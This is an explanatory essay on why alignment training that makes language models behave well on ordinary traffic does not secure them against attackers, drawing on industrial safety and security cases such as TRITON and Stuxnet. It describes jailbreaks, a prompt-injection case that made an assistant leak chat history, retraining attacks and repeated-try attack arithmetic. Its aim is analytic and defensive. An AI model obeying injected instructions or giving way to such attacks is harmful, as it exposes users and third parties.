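# Why training models to behave well may not make them secure against adversaries

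## What do safety, security and alignment training mean?

In alignment training, developers reward a language model for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. This stage comes after the model has learned to produce fluent text, and it is a large part of why a commercial chatbot refuses to help with a poisoning. Whether the model still behaves well when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave is a separate question.

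Suppose a company opens a chatbot to the public. Over three months it handles five million conversations about recipes, tax forms and homework, and reviewers who read a large sample find almost no problems. Then one person spends a weekend rewording a request the model has refused, and the fortieth version works. The training has barely failed by the reviewers' measure, with one bad conversation in five million, but it has completely failed to stop that person, and anyone else who gets hold of the wording can try it too.

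Engineers who run chemical plants, power stations and pipelines distinguished safety from security long before chatbots existed.

### Accidents and attacks in industry

These engineers mostly use "safety" to mean freedom from harm caused by accidents, faults and errors, such as a stuck valve, a drifting sensor or a misread dial. Security is the protection of a system against people who deliberately try to misuse or damage it. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of fourteen methods for studying the two together, defines safety as the absence of unintended failures and security as the absence of malicious attacks.

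Academic writers distinguish safety from security not only by the cause of harm but also by its direction, as Bieder and Pettersen Gould explain in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a collection of essays on hazardous industries. In this sense, a system is safe if it does not harm its surroundings, and secure if its surroundings cannot harm it. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes world standards for electrical equipment, defines the words this way in its online dictionary, Electropedia. The entry for *safety* (2013) defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside", and the entry for *security* (2013) defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk to the equipment "from the outside".

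The two distinctions often agree, which is probably why people slide between them. They do not always. Picture a chemical works beside a river. A saboteur gets into its control system and opens a valve, and toxic gas drifts over the next village. Sorted by cause, this is a security event, because somebody meant it. Sorted by direction it is a safety event, because the plant harmed its surroundings. The following spring the river floods the control room. Nobody intended that, so by cause it belongs to safety, but the harm came from outside and struck the plant, so by direction it belongs to security. (The saboteur is not far-fetched. The people behind the TRITON attack, which came to light in 2017, reached a plant's safety instrumented system, the separate controller that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits.)

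For language models, it is more useful to distinguish safety from security by the cause of harm than by its direction. Most of the harm people worry about from a chatbot falls on users or third parties, so sorting by direction would put harm caused by an attacker in the same category as harm caused by an honest mistake about a drug dose.

Actual standards are messier than either scheme. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2007) counts "intentional or unintentional interference" with a control system as a security matter, so a technician who plugs in the wrong cable has caused a security problem. In *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), its guidance on applying the safety and security standards to one plant, the IEC concedes that "safety", "security" and "risk" can be consistent within each family of standards but inconsistent when a plant has to follow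 both. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and also found overlaps and contradictions. They proposed a grid that crosses the two distinctions, so that speakers can specify which meaning they intend.

Many languages use the same word for safety and security. Spiekermann, in a chapter on safety, security and privacy, lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. French has a second word, *sûreté*, but its meaning varies. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* reserves it for protection against malicious acts, except in the phrase for nuclear safety. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) also use one word for both, and Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*,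 think this affects diplomacy. American officials found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, which could expose weaknesses in their own systems, so they had to specify which of the two they were discussing. Talks about "AI safety" could cause the same problem.

### How developers train a model to behave

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of web pages, books and code, and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. They do this by minimising the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). This average does not depend on whether the text shows good conduct, so unless developers filter out abusive pages, the model learns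 to continue them just as it learns to continue hospital leaflets.

Alignment training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write or select pairs of requests and good answers, and the developers continue training the model with the same objective, now applied to the answers. Some pairs contain requests the model should turn down, and the good answer is a refusal. The model learns by imitating the answers to requests that somebody thought to include.

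Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so developers then train the model using comparisons. The model produces two answers to a request x, and a person marks the better one. The developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score r. Its loss on one comparison is −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the better answer scores well above the worse. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its own answers, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. RLHF improves on imitation by correcting answers the model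 actually gives, but the requests still come from a collection the developers put together.

Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, trains a model using a written list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its judgements of harmlessness replace human ones in training the reward model. This saves a great deal of human labour and makes the standard of judgement easier to inspect. But training still adjusts the weights towards whatever scores well on a pool of collected requests, and no separate mechanism enforces the principles when the model is in use.

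Qi and colleagues describe the common pattern as risk minimisation. Developers gather red-teaming examples, which are forbidden requests that testers have thought up, and fine-tune the model to make it less likely to comply with them. Formally, they look for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x) over requests x drawn from a collection D. D contains only requests that the developers have already seen or imagined. Ordinary users mostly write requests that are similar to those in D or so harmless that the difference doesn't matter, but someone who wants to get round the training has every reason to write something different.

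Security work is concerned with the worst input an opponent can find, whereas this recipe is based on the average input. In adversarial training, developers try to move the recipe toward the worst case by generating attacks during training and teaching the model to resist them. The line between adversarial training and the ordinary recipe is blurry, because a developer can also add known attacks to D and train as before.

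A commercial product also has safeguard layers, which are protections outside the model, such as a classifier that screens inputs or outputs, an access check, or a limit on the tools the model can use. When such a product refuses a request, the refusal may come entirely from these layers rather than from alignment training.

### Who attacks, and with what

The IEC calls an attack "an intelligent act that is a deliberate attempt" to get past a system's protections. Testing a defence against such acts requires a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. Threat models for language models differ mainly in what the attacker can access.

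The attacker in the opening case is a malicious user, whose only access to the model is the text box. The input that finally works is a jailbreak, which gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse. The victim, if there is one, is someone else.

In a prompt injection, the user is more likely to be the victim. A third party hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had typed them. The attacker may never have an account with the service. In a 2024 case that Qi and colleagues cite, planted text could make Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses, write links that sent the user's chat history to an attacker's server when clicked. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the injected instruction may ask for something innocent in itself, like forwarding a file, which a model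 would be right to do if its user asked. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not obviously help with that, because the model has to keep track of who made the request.

Another kind of attacker can retrain the model's weights. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, others sell a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a thief could steal the weights. Alignment training adjusts the weights, and further training can adjust them again, so this attacker does not need to find a clever input. Safeguard layers do not help much either once the model runs on the attacker's machine, because the attacker can leave them out.

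Any of these people may be an adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence and changes method in response. The weekend rewording is a crude example. A defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks has not been tested against a realistic opponent, who would learn from failure.

Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated budget. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working and the attacker gets a hundred attempts per goal, the success rate is 1% per attempt but 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, per goal. A success rate therefore means very little without its budget.

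### Does security belong inside AI safety?

Writers on AI have inherited the confusion between "safety" and "security" and added to it. Qi and colleagues cite an influential 2016 paper that treats AI safety mainly as preventing accidents, a 2021 paper that classes many security problems as safety, and some people in the security community who regard safety as a branch of security. The labels also affect funding. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excludes work on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded such work under another heading. Meta's report on its Llama 2 models mentions safety far more than security. Qi and colleagues counted 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of the five about attacks on the model.

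The paper compares safety and security along four dimensions: what each protects, what threat it assumes, how it frames the problem mathematically, and how governments and courts treat it. The first two match the distinctions made in industry. Safety concerns the harm a system does to the world and mostly assumes accidents, whereas security concerns the system itself and assumes an adversary. One incident can involve both. When someone breaks a model's guardrail, that is a security failure, and the harm that follows in the world is a safety failure.

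Qi and colleagues mainly advise judging alignment training separately on accidents and on attacks. They argue that it reduces accidental harm and that its weakness against adversaries does not cancel this benefit, though people tend to conclude that the training is worthless when a jailbreak makes the news. They cite a 2019 image-recognition study in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made classifiers noticeably more robust to ordinary image corruption. The paper is conceptual and includes no new experiments, so it does not measure the size of either effect. The advice still seems right, and it also implies that a developer's good record on ordinary conversations does not show how the model would hold up against someone who spends a weekend attacking it.

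Qi and colleagues argue that a chatbot's guardrail is worth protecting for its own sake, because the next model behind the same guardrail will contain more knowledge. They are answering a standard objection to taking jailbreaks seriously at all, that the bomb recipe a jailbroken chatbot produces tends to be naive and impractical. The objection had some force as a point about the damage done by the models of 2024, but their answer has held up well.

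In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue for a firmer boundary between the two, based on intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They object to the broader usage of the *International AI Safety Report*, a 2025 expert assessment that counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. They classify RLHF and Constitutional AI as safety methods.

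Their best argument is an analogy from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number she computes from the text. If noise on the line garbles the message, the checksum Bob computes no longer matches hers, and he knows something went wrong. But if Eve alters the message on purpose, she can attach a new checksum that fits her version, since anyone can compute one. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. The checksum does a different job from the code, not a weaker version of the same job, so a longer checksum would catch more noise but still wouldn't stop Eve. Only experiments can show whether alignment training is like the checksum in this respect or gives some real resistance to a deliberate attacker.

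A boundary drawn by intent is awkward because the model cannot see intent. A novelist and someone planning a poisoning may type the same sentence. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area that includes people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Lin and colleagues also allow that a safety flaw can weaken security. By their definition, a model that is too trusting has a safety flaw, and the same flaw makes prompt injection easier. Intent is therefore useful for sorting incidents afterwards but a poor basis for designing a test. A tester does better to fix what the attacker may type, plant or retrain, and how many tries they get, and then measure what happens, regardless of users' motives.

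## What happened when attackers reached plants built to be safe?

Attackers broke into industrial plants, such as refineries and uranium enrichment works, years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. Engineers had carefully protected these plants against accidents, so the break-ins give some evidence of how well such protection works against attackers.

### Layers of protection

In a vessel where a chemical reaction gives off heat, an ordinary control system continuously reads the temperature and pressure and adjusts the valves to hold both near their targets. If the pressure climbs anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator has a few minutes to respond. If nobody does, the pressure reaches a higher limit and the safety instrumented system cuts off the feed, using its own sensor, controller and valve. If that fails too, the gas pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, which contains no electronics.

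A safety instrumented system acts automatically, without an operator's approval. E&E News, an energy news outlet, compares it to a household circuit breaker. Giles (2019), writing in MIT Technology Review, calls such systems the last line of defence against life-threatening disasters. This slightly understates the role of relief valves, which are also a last defence, but they only deal with pressure, and a refinery can fail in many other ways.

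The layers help only to the extent that they are separate. If the control system and the safety system shared a sensor, one broken sensor would give both the same wrong reading. Engineers therefore keep the two systems separate and then estimate how much each layer reduces the risk.

### What a safety integrity level certifies

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown, the average probability that it fails when needed must be below 1 in 10 for SIL 1, 1 in 100 for SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 for SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. A draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), allows no target below 1 in 100,000 for a single system, on the grounds that complex electronics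 cannot currently do better.

Part of the evidence for such a figure comes from component failure rates. Suppose three processors vote on whether to shut down, and the shutdown function fails only if at least two of them fail. If each fails independently with probability p, the function fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 1 in 3,400 when p is 1 in 100. Real failures are not fully independent, since one overheated cabinet can ruin all three processors, so engineers add an allowance for shared causes, based on experience with heat, damp and bad maintenance. That experience doesn't cover an attacker who defeats the vote by loading the same altered program into all three processors, and component failure rates don't measure how likely such an attack is.

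The rest of the evidence concerns mistakes in design and software, which the standard calls systematic faults. The IEC concedes that nobody can generally put a probability on these, but a developer who has met all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling them may still claim the target figure. An SIL therefore rests partly on a calculated failure rate and partly on evidence of careful work, and both assume that failures come from worn parts and honest mistakes. The draft calls for engineers to consider malevolent acts when they analyse hazards, but it leaves precautions against intruders to other standards.

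### TRITON

In August 2017 a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia shut itself down because intruders had been trying to reprogram its safety controllers. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues describe the attack in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), written for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They call the malware, TRITON, the first publicly reported to target a safety instrumented system. They do not name the plant, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. The FBI attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute in a warning to industry, *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

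The attackers moved from the company's office network to the plant's network, and from there to the safety controllers. Jeffries and colleagues, relying on the security firm Mandiant, say they were in the corporate network at least a year before they reached the safety system. Other accounts give different dates. The head of Dragos, another security firm, dates the intrusion to 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). According to a US indictment, the accused, a Russian programmer, got in only in May 2017, though his own part may simply have begun then.

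A process that is running correctly will keep doing so after its safety system is disabled, according to a US government analysis relayed by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017). The danger is that something else then goes wrong, by accident or because the same attackers cause it, and nothing stops it. E&E News reports that investigators believed the intruders had also reached the ordinary control system. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide and possible explosions.

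The controllers instead went to a safe state and stopped the process after the application code in redundant processors failed a validation check. FireEye, Mandiant's parent company at the time, gave this explanation in findings it published that December, which CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes. According to MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*, the plant stayed down for more than a week.

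The safety design deserves credit because the controllers shut down when their code looked wrong, which exposed the intruders and meant that the company lost money but no one died. How much credit it deserves is harder to say. Jeffries and colleagues write that the malware failed to get past the controller's internal security mechanisms, whereas the FBI attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. FireEye, quoted in Security Affairs' *Triton malware*, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were working towards physical damage and stopped the plant by mistake. These accounts are compatible, but if the FBI is right, the check worked much like the checksum on Alice's message to Bob, catching an error that the attackers could have learned to avoid. Jeffries and colleagues add that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that TRITON could cause physical damage.

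The attackers did get a second try, because the August shutdown was not the first. One Saturday evening in June, a safety controller had shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. The plant took the controller offline and sent its main processors to a California laboratory run by the manufacturer, Schneider Electric. Schneider told Dark Reading that cutting the power had wiped the memory, so its staff could only test whether the processors performed their safety function. They passed, and Schneider sent them back.

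Gutmanis blames Schneider for treating the June failure as mechanical, which he says gave the attackers another two months. Schneider replies that its customer had not suspected an attack and that its own people were not on site, though E&E News reports that Schneider specialists ran tests there. Either way, the procedure made sense for a broken part. An engineer removes the part, tests it, and puts it back if it passes. A part that passes looks as if it has an intermittent fault, and nothing in the routine would prompt the engineer to look for an attacker.

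According to the indictment, summarised in Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the attackers meanwhile returned with updated malware, which spread to more controllers within hours before a safety check stopped the plant again. Gutmanis counted six affected controllers. Unlike an equipment fault, the attackers also studied the company's response, breaking into a file server some weeks later to learn about it.

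Defenders of the safety engineers can fairly argue that the safety design was sound but poorly protected. The controllers had a physical key switch, and the attackers could overwrite only those that staff had left in "program" mode. Jeffries and colleagues also fault the plant for not properly separating the safety network from the rest. Gutmanis said that the plant's architecture was secure "on paper" but its firewall was badly configured.

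### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, an earlier attack discovered in 2010, also targeted protective equipment. It damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. *Case Studies*, a set of lecture slides (Hankin, 2022), describes two lines of attack. One changed the speed of the rotors, and the other took over the cascade protection system, which relieved excess pressure and kept groups of centrifuges running when individual machines failed. A single controller managed 984 centrifuges.

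The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) describes the attack on the protection system as the stealthier of the two, and says nobody would ever have found it without the later, cruder version. In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quotes Ralph Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it. The attackers wanted the damage at the enrichment plant to look like the result of unreliable equipment, whereas an attack in Saudi Arabia was mistaken for a technical fault by luck.

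Two famous cases can't show how often this happens. They are also a biased sample, because intruders who make no mistakes go unnoticed and are never studied. Investigators know about TRITON because it shut down the plant, and about the stealthier half of Stuxnet because of the more conspicuous half.

### How the standards divide the work

The current edition of IEC 61508, from the IEC (2010), was published in April of that year, shortly before Stuxnet came to light, and already took into account that security can affect safety. Detailed security requirements are in a separate series, IEC 62443, which has a plant divide its equipment into zones with similar security needs and control the channels between them, called conduits. The series also grades protection by the threat it is meant to withstand, from casual misuse at security level 1 to a skilled, motivated and well-funded attacker at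 level 4. Security levels are therefore rough threat models and cannot be converted into SILs, which are failure rates.

IEC TR 63069, the 2019 technical report on applying both standards to one plant, relies on the idea of a security environment, an area in which all relevant security countermeasures are "in place and effective". Safety engineers assume in their analysis that the safety system sits inside such an area. Security specialists are responsible for making that assumption true and keeping it true.

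This division of labour is sensible, and it makes explicit a condition that SIL calculations had mostly left unstated. But it depends almost entirely on the countermeasures being effective. The Saudi refinery had a firewall and key switches, so many of the countermeasures were in place, and a safety engineer reading the plans could have assumed the security environment was sound. TR 63069 is also only guidance, and it does not invalidate a safety certificate when somebody leaves a key in the wrong position.

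None of this has changed much since. In mid-2026 the IEC still listed the 2019 edition of TR 63069 as current, with 2026 as the year in which its committee decides whether to confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. A more ambitious document, IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), set out joint requirements for the whole life of a control system, but the IEC withdrew it in January 2025. (Specifications of that type expire after a few years unless they become full standards, so the withdrawal may not reflect a judgement on the content.)

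The IEC (2026) lists a third edition of IEC 61508 as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Under the announced scope, the new edition would handle security as the current one does. Engineers must consider malevolent acts in the hazard and risk analysis, and the standard refers them to IEC 62443 and TR 63069 for all other security matters.

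### From controllers to models

A developer who reports one bad conversation in five million is making a claim similar to an SIL. The claim depends on nobody deliberately looking for the failures, and developers who quote such figures do not always state this assumption. TR 63069 at least names the equivalent assumption for plant engineers and makes somebody responsible for it.

The plant engineers' remedy transfers much less well to AI models. After TRITON, the FBI advised companies to put safety controllers on isolated networks, lock them in cabinets, audit the physical keys, and let data out through one-way gateways. A plant can do this because a safety controller needs very little outside input, mostly readings from a few sensors. But a chatbot has to accept whatever the public types, and an assistant that handles email has to read messages from strangers, so neither could do its job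 if it were isolated.

The comparison does hold for an attacker who wants to retrain a model. TRITON's operators tried to rewrite the program in the controllers, and the nearest equivalent is changing a model's weights. A developer that has not published the weights can guard them much as a plant guards a locked cabinet. A jailbreak, however, is ordinary text and does not change the weights, so resistance has to come from the model's own behaviour or from safeguard layers that process the same text.

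## Why does a low accident rate say little about attackers?

A developer who counts one bad conversation in five million has measured the average failure rate over the requests that ordinary people send. Attackers look for the few requests that go wrong and send only those. This difference is the main reason to think that good behaviour falls short of security.

### Average loss and worst loss

Alignment training, in the simplified form that Qi and colleagues give it, is a search for

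min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D.

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, and the loss L(θ, x) is larger when the model's answer to x is worse. D is the developers' collection of requests, treated as a list of possible inputs with a frequency for each. E is the average loss, with each input counted in proportion to its frequency, and "min over θ" means choosing the weights that make this average smallest.

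Someone responsible for security would want to solve a different problem:

min over θ of max L(θ, x), with x anywhere in A.

A is the set of inputs an attacker can send, and max selects the input in A with the largest loss. The developer chooses the weights before the attacker chooses the input, and wants the weights that minimize the damage from the attacker's best choice. Qi and colleagues call this a minimax game. The objective doesn't include how often each input occurs, so a request that ordinary users almost never type counts as much as "hello".

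If L is the probability that the model gives a forbidden answer to x, the average is the accident rate and the maximum is the attacker's chance of success with the best single input. An attacker can type anything an ordinary user can, and an average is never larger than the maximum, so a low maximum guarantees a low accident rate. But the maximum can be high even when the accident rate is low.

Suppose two chatbots, one brittle and one leaky, each have an accident rate of one in a million across a million equally common requests. The brittle chatbot always gives a forbidden answer to one particular request and handles the other 999,999 perfectly. The leaky chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a forbidden answer to any request. A reviewer counting failures in ordinary traffic would probably never tell them apart. But the maximum loss, meaning the chance of failure on the worst request,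 is 1 for the brittle chatbot and one in a million for the leaky one.

Reading more conversations doesn't help much. If reviewers check five million randomly chosen conversations and find no failures, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) lets them say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.6 in a million. But that bound applies only to conversations drawn from D. An input that ordinary users would practically never type has almost no weight in D, so another five billion conversations might not turn it up either. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) repeats a suggestion from 2014 that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong, could have extremely low probability. If so, sampling ordinary inputs is very unlikely to find them.

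### Three routes to failure

Suppose a system can fail by three independent routes, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. An accident happens if the system fails by at least one of them. It avoids all three failures with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the accident probability is 0.496. An attacker who gets one try will choose the route most likely to work and succeed with probability 0.3.

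Now an engineer closes the 0.2 route. The accident probability falls by about a quarter, to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. The attacker would not have used that route and still succeeds with probability 0.3, so the change makes the system safer but no more secure against this attacker.

| Route closed | Accident | Attacker with one try | Attacker who tries every route once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.3 | 0.496 |
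| The 0.1 route | 0.44 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| The 0.2 route | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| The 0.3 route | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

Engineers' diagrams treat accidents and attacks differently. A fault tree breaks an unwanted event down into the failures that could cause it, and an attack tree breaks it down into an attacker's steps. Both use OR-gates where any one of several branches is enough. Kolb and colleagues explain that the value of an OR-gate in a fault tree is the sum of its branches' probabilities minus their overlap. In an attack tree, it is the largest value among the branches. In one example, the same diagram with the same numbers gives 0.496 as a fault tree and 0.3 as an attack tree.

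The maximum rule assumes that the attacker must pick one branch. An attacker who can try every route once, without failed tries alerting anyone, succeeds with probability 0.496, the same as the accident figure, and closing the 0.2 route now helps against attacks too. The two rules therefore differ mainly because of how many tries the attacker gets, rather than because of malice. An attacker who can also repeat a route can do better. Three tries at the 0.3 route succeed with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, if the tries are independent.

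The example unrealistically favors the defender by using the same three numbers for accidents and for attacks, which makes a single attack look less likely to succeed than an accident is to happen. In practice, the chance that something breaks by itself can be very different from the chance that it breaks when someone tries to break it. For instance, one altered program can defeat all three voting processors of a shutdown system, even though they hardly ever fail together by chance.

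### Finding a failure once, or asking a thousand times

Qi and colleagues make the same point about rare failures in general. A failure that somebody might trigger by accident one time in a million might happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it.

The brittle chatbot fails about five times in five million ordinary conversations, and the users involved may not even notice. But if somebody finds a wording that triggers the failure and posts it on a forum, a thousand people can paste it in and make the chatbot fail a thousand times in an afternoon. Finding the wording by blind guessing would take about a million tries, but only one person has to do it, and an adaptive attacker may need far fewer. Until the developer notices and blocks the wording, anyone can reuse it with almost no effort.

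No wording works better than any other against a leaky chatbot, so an attacker gains nothing by reusing one that worked before. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can send the same request again and may get a different answer. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.001 and a thousand tries, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (A hundred tries at 1% give about the same result, because the chance is always close to 1 − 1/e when the number of tries is 1/p.) Three thousand tries raise it to about 95%. A developer could truthfully advertise that this model refuses 99.9% of the time, even though a short script would get past it within a day.

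The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which is doubtful for real models, because whatever made a model refuse a request will probably still apply on the next try. An average success rate of 0.001 could mean that every forbidden request has that chance of working, or that one request in a thousand always works and the rest never do. Repeating a refused request can work in the first case, but in the second the attacker has to try a different one.

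### Noise and attack in image recognition

Image recognition researchers encountered the difference between average and worst-case performance some years before chatbots, and they could measure both. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines two quantities for a classifier f that sees a picture x with correct label y. Corruption robustness is the average probability that f(c(x)) = y over corruptions c, such as snow, fog, motion blur and bad compression, weighted by how common they are. Adversarial robustness is the smallest probability that f(x + δ) = y over all changes δ of size less than a small limit b. An attacker can choose δ to fool a particular classifier, whereas corruptions like fog don't depend on which classifier is used.

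Qi and colleagues cite a study of Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against attacks. The defence had been bypassed, but it still made a classifier steadier under ordinary disturbances.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) looked for connections more systematically in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They trained networks to sort pictures of birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, then divided each network's accuracy on disturbed pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. A network with no special training scored 0.81 on pictures with Gaussian noise and 0.79 on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots). A network trained on Gaussian noise alone scored 0.98 on both. Training on one kind of blur likewise helped with other kinds, so robustness carries over between similar accidents. But Laugros and colleagues conclude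 that robustness to common disturbances is independent of robustness to attacks.

They write that they "prove" this, which is too strong for experiments with two closely related network designs on five kinds of animal. The result is also slightly at odds with that of Hendrycks and Dietterich, since a defence built against attacks shouldn't help with fog if robustness to attacks and robustness to natural disturbances are fully independent. Still, both papers support the weaker claim that a good score against natural disturbances is poor evidence of a good score against attackers. The problem may well be worse for language, because the attacker in the image experiments could alter each picture only slightly, whereas someone writing to a chatbot can change every word.

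### A theorem about behaviour that training makes rare

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a trained language model always has some bad inputs left for an attacker to find.

They begin by giving every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

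P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P is the probability the model gives to any stretch of text. It combines a well-behaved component, P₊, with an ill-behaved one, P₋, which can be pictured as what the model learned from the nastier part of its training data. α is the weight of P₋ before anyone types anything, and good alignment training makes it tiny.

The theorem assumes that α is above zero, so training has made the behaviour rare without removing it. It also assumes that P₋ stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Finally, the two components must remain distinguishable. For each new sentence in a sequence drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must on average exceed some fixed number β.

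From there the proof is mostly Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing as P₋ and not as P₊ are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). A prompt made of sentences typical of P₋ multiplies the odds by roughly e^β per sentence. However small α was to begin with, enough such sentences will overwhelm it. Precisely, for any small ε there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

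sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so a short prompt can trigger even a very rare behaviour. For two behaviours in Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. Some common protections add little to this length. If the developer has the model write n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β extra sentences, which is about 1.4 for a thousand answers and a β of 5.

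They also tested this on a real model, Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋ to write the prompts. The original model lost its good behaviour after a few sentences, close to the estimate of three from their fitted values. Starting the prompt with a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The tests covered only attitudes, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", so they don't show that the method can get a model to write correct instructions for something dangerous.

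### Does the theorem apply to real models?

This result depends heavily on its assumptions, so calling it "solid mathematical proof" that nobody can fix jailbreaking goes too far. That claim appears in *jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

A model could ignore its prompt completely and produce a bad sentence with probability α every time. Bad sentences would always be possible, but no prompt would make them more likely. The theorem doesn't cover this model, because the model can't be split into one component that is always bad and another that is good. Wolf and colleagues assume, in effect, that a model has a hidden character, good or bad, and infers from the prompt which one it is supposed to be. Under that assumption, it is nearly obvious that enough evidence for the bad character will bring it out. A real model might not work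 this way. It might give less weight to part of its input, or return to good behaviour halfway through an answer, and developers might train it to be more careful after a page of abuse.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, but a seriously harmful answer may need pages of correct detail. The guarantee also applies only to models whose weights stay fixed, and they suggest that methods that steer a model's internal workings as it runs may avoid it.

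It is also not enough to assume that a bad output has a probability above zero. Language models usually give every possible next token a positive probability, so before any truncation, every possible text has a positive probability too. That includes recipes the model has never learned and could produce only by extreme luck, so a positive probability alone is no use to an attacker. The theorem requires a coherent bad component, and we would have to study actual models to learn whether training leaves one behind.

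Two later papers start from different assumptions. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) splits a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the phrasing around it. The attacker may change only the query. If harmful answers to a concept remain among the model's possible outputs after alignment, and the model still gives sensible answers, then under the paper's further assumptions jailbreaks cannot be prevented. This result does not depend on the model having a hidden character. The assumption that harmful answers survive alignment has some empirical support, because other researchers had extracted such answers from aligned models with plain requests, just by changing how the model picks its words.

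Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, start from the observation that lowering a probability never makes it zero. They put filters around a range of models and let the filters check more and more candidate answers. For every model, the measured rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence because they judged harm by keywords. A refusal containing a suspicious word could count as harmful, and such errors would keep the measured rate above zero even if the filters were perfect.

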